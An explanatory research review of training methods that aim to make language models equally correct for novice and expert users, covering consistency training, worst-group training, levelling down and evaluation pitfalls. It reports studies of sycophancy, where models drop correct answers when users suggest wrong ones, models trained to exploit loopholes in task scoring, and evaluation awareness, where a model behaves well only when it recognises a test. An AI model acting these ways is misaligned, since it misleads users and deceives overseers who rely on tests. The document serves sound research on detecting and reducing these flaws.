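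Keeping correctness the same for every user is a special case of consistency training, which covers any method that trains a model to respond similarly to related inputs. Africa and Mani (2026) write the general objective in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* as the expected distance between a model's outputs under two variations. The developer chooses the variations, the part of the output to compare and the measure of distance. Here, the variations are users and the compared part is the content.

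On a multiple-choice test, the content is the chosen option. For open-ended answers, the developer needs a way to extract the facts, such as another model that lists an answer's claims. If the training compared the words directly, it would penalise a model for explaining something simply to a beginner.

The choice of measure also matters. Prabhune and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model's recommendations about jobs and investments more consistent across users, with gender as the example attribute. In one pair of prompts, a boy and a girl asked the same question about which colleges to choose for a master's in AI. The training rewarded answers that were informative and similar in entropy, a measure of how much information a text contains. The trained model's answers varied less than the original's.

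That study comes close to training a model to give every user the same content, but it doesn't show that users got equally correct answers. Two answers can contain the same amount of information but different facts. The researchers also deliberately chose advice with no single right answer, so there was no correct answer for the training to preserve.

### Consistency training step by step

The best-known version grew out of work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the following way:

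1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its reasoning and answer. This is the clean version.
2. They added a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. They trained the model to give its recorded clean response when it received the question with the cue.

The method needs no answer key, because the model's own response is the target. The researchers picked the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. If the suggestion had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

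The researchers measured a cue's influence as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. On types of task not used in training, the influence of a suggested answer fell from 23 percentage points to 3. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on its own clean responses without any cues, which reduced the figure only to 16.

The training also reduced the average influence of eight kinds of cue that it had not covered, from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The benefit varied widely by cue. Asking "Are you sure?" made the original model abandon a correct answer half the time, and the trained model 17% of the time. But when the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order still changed its choice about as often as before (51% and 49%). Chua and colleagues suspect that this is harder to fix because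 the prompt contains no particular words for the model to learn to ignore.

The effect of a novice's writing style may be hard to remove for the same reason, since spelling and vocabulary run through the question itself, whereas a biography is a separate piece of text in front of it. Chua and colleagues also found that training did not make their model's answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. The entropy of its answers, which would be 0 if it always chose the same option, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after.

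Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested newer models. They compared the method above, which matches the model's outputs, with one that matches its activations. Writing $h$ for the activations at position $t$ in the text and layer $l$ of the network, the second method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{cued prompt}) - h_{\text{original},t,l}(\text{clean prompt})\big\|^2\Big]$$

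The average covers only the text at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because matching every position made the model behave erratically. The table shows how often two of the models avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and their accuracy on the same test, MMLU, without suggestions.

| Model | Measure | Original | Matched outputs | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Avoided the suggested wrong answer (%) | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
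| Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy without suggestions (%) | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoided the suggested wrong answer (%) | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy without suggestions (%) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The gains were large for Gemma, an open model, and small for Gemini, which was already fairly resistant to suggestions. When the researchers trained Gemini on target answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier study, its accuracy on prompts without suggestions fell to 66.4%. The targets should therefore come from the current version of the model that the developer is correcting.

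To apply the method to user-dependent quality, a developer would record the model's answer to the ovulation question alone, then train the model to give the same facts when the villager's biography precedes the question. If the question is written in a novice's voice, the developer would record the answer to a neutrally worded version. Training the model to copy the recorded answer word for word would also teach it to ignore the reader's level, so the developer could first have the answer rewritten in simpler words and check that every fact survived. I don't know of a test of this variant.

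### Worst-group training

Ordinary training reduces the average loss, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Worst-group training reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of questions $x$ and correct answers $y$ in group $g$. The developer labels every training example with its group, calculates each group's loss and adjusts the parameters mainly for the worst one. As that group improves, another may become the worst, and the training shifts towards it.

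Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested worst-group training on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. In the sentence task, a model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so models learned to treat those words as a sign of contradiction and did badly on pairs where this shortcut failed. Worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group of pairs from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

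The method worked on that task only when the researchers stopped training early. Without early stopping, the worst group scored 66.4% with the method and 65.7% with ordinary training. A large network can memorise nearly all of its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the method almost nothing to improve. Developers have to prevent this, for instance by stopping early or penalising large parameter values.

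Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This term is ten times larger for a group with 100 examples than for one with 10,000. It makes training focus more on small groups, because a model that does well on a few training examples may still do badly on new ones.

When answer quality depends on the user, the groups would be voices or user profiles. The method needs group labels only during training, not when the finished model is used. But the groups must contain the same questions. If experts ask harder questions, their loss will be higher, and training will concentrate on experts.

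Wrong answer keys can also harm training, because a model can overfit the noise in a group whose labels are far noisier than the others' (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). If many novice versions of the questions lack a fact that the answer key depends on, the novices' loss will stay high however well the model answers, and the training will keep pushing it to memorise bad keys. Training data therefore needs the same-answer check as much as tests do.

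None of these training studies varied how expert the user seemed.

| Method | What researchers have tested it on | Evidence on perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer objectively | Random and fitting user profiles, with and without the instruction | Profiles for authority and reading level, but only with the instruction on |
| Removing cues from the input | Nothing in the studies above | Only a proposal |
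| Rewarding stable information | Gender | None |
| Consistency training | Suggested answers and other misleading cues | None |
| Worst-group training | Image backgrounds, hair colour and gender, negation words | None |

Akpinar and colleagues list training on prompts that contain user profiles as a possible remedy, but they have not tried it.

### Closing the gap by making answers worse

Suppose a model is right 94% of the time for experts and 70% for novices. One kind of training would make it right 72% of the time for both. Another would make it right 94% of the time for experts and 88% for novices. The first closes the gap, but experts lose 22 points and novices gain 2. The second leaves a gap of 6 points, but novices gain 18 points and experts do no worse.

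The first outcome is close to what philosophers call levelling down. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), levelling down takes something valuable from the better-off group to reduce a disparity without directly improving anything for the worse-off group. The example would fit this definition exactly if both groups had ended at 70%.

Whether training favours this outcome depends on the objective. The table assumes equal numbers of experts and novices, and two possible answers to each question. The task loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experts' answers to the novices'.

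| Measure | Before (94%, 70%) | Levelled down (72%, 72%) | Novices improved (94%, 88%) | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in points | 24 | 0 | 6 | Levelled down |
| Divergence | 0.181 | 0 | 0.020 | Levelled down |
| Average accuracy | 82% | 72% | 91% | Novices improved |
| Accuracy for the worse-served group | 70% | 72% | 88% | Novices improved |
| Task loss | 0.209 | 0.329 | 0.095 | Novices improved |

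A developer who only minimises the gap gets the levelled-down model. Worst-group training favours the improved one. The combined objective does too, unless $\lambda$ is very large. The levelled-down model has the lower total only when

$$0.329 < 0.095 + 0.020\lambda, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > 11.4$$

using unrounded values. But training may fail to find the improved model, in which case the relevant comparison is with the starting point. There, the levelled-down model has the lower total as soon as $\lambda$ is above 0.66. Worst-group accuracy also rates it two points above the starting point. Either measure could therefore show progress while the average user gets ten points less accuracy.

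The safeguard is to report each group's accuracy before and after training, and to reject a fix that lowers any group's accuracy by more than chance would explain. It also helps to change only the novices' answers, since the model already answers the experts correctly. Consistency training does this by holding the clean answer fixed as the target. Training on one kind of prompt can still affect answers to others, because the same parameters produce them all. Gemini's accuracy on prompts without suggestions fell by a point or two in both versions of the training that Irpan and colleagues tried.

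### Errors copied from the clean answer

Consistency training assumes that the clean answer is good. On SimpleQA, about two thirds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training targets would be wrong, so the training would make the model give those wrong answers more consistently to every user.

Claude 3 Sonnet did better on biomedical questions when the user's profile fitted the question. It could lose that gain if the developer trained it to answer those users as it answers with no profile.

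Africa and Mani show what happens when the flaw is stable. They trained open models to have one of four flaws, applied seven methods of consistency training, and counted how often each method reduced the flaw. The methods reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. Other flaws, including a tendency to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, usually became less common. Because the models were trained to have these flaws, the result shows what can happen but doesn't predict how often it will.

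When a question has a known answer, the developer can drop it from training if the clean answer is wrong. To test for copied errors, they can take questions not used in training where the original model's clean answer was wrong, and count how many users got the right answer before training but no longer do.

### Invariance only to the trained cues

A model may learn to ignore biographies at the start of a prompt and still respond to everything else. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four consistency training methods on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In training, the user's suggested answer always came before the question. When it also came first in testing, every method removed at least 80% of the errors it caused. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that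 match internal computations removed only 14% to 28%.

Training one of the methods with the cue in four different positions made the fix work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it made the fix half as strong at the start. Position is likely to matter for user profiles too, because a product may insert memory notes at the top of the prompt while the user mentions leaving school at fourteen in the last line.

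Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether "held-out" means new questions or new types of cue. A developer who trains on biographies should hold out several things:

- new biographies in the same position, which only show whether the model memorised the old ones;
- the same facts as a memory note, in an earlier conversation or at the end of the message;
- cues of another type, such as dialect, second-language phrasing or lay vocabulary.

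The last group is the one that tests whether the model's answers no longer depend on how expert the user seems. It should include a meaningless edit, such as extra spaces, as a control.

### Loss of useful adaptation

Training a model to ignore irrelevant information about the user may also teach it to ignore information that matters. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the model followed each kind of cue more than half the time. Afterwards, it followed both far less, and the correct cue lost about as much influence as the wrong one.

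They then changed one of the methods so that its targets took account of whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the whole fix. They point to a different approach that seems to work better, in which researchers used cues that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right.

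Chua and colleagues found a related drawback. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, although scores on a general test of following instructions did not fall. The model could likewise disregard a user's request for an answer in plain words or mention of a penicillin allergy.

A developer can guard against this by mixing two kinds of user profile in the training data. Some should contain details that leave the answer's content unchanged, such as a job or a hobby. Others should contain details that change it, such as a pregnancy, and each of these needs its own correct answer. The held-out test should include both kinds, with details that the training data didn't contain. For example, a developer who trained on pregnancy might test on kidney disease.

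Readability needs a separate check, because an answer can keep every fact and still be too hard for the person who asked to understand. One way is to compare the answers given to novices and experts, which should state the same facts at different reading levels. A better check is to have lay readers answer a few questions about the subject after reading each answer.

### Good behaviour only on recognised tests

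Data for training a model to be equally correct for every user would probably look much like a test of that ability, with a tidy question, a short user profile and a known answer. The model could learn to ignore the user in that format but still give some users worse answers in ordinary chats. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the training would never have covered ordinary chats. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, could produce the same pattern.

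To check, the developer can ask the model the same held-out questions in two formats. The first is the format of the training data, and the second puts each question in the middle of an ordinary conversation, with wording based on real users' messages and no lettered options. If the gap between novices and experts is one point in the first format and six in the second, the training has fixed the problem mostly in the training format. The comparison should use the model's written answers. Gupta and colleagues found that a common shortcut, which reads the answer from the model's first output token, disagreed with the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

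Developers also need to repeat the check, because they keep training their models. When Gupta and colleagues trained their corrected models further on harmless instruction data, the models followed cues more often. The original model did too after the same training, so part of the increase was a general effect of further training. Training on users' ratings could be worse, since it can teach a model which users reward bad answers. A developer should rerun the held-out tests on the version it plans to release, not only on the version it corrected.
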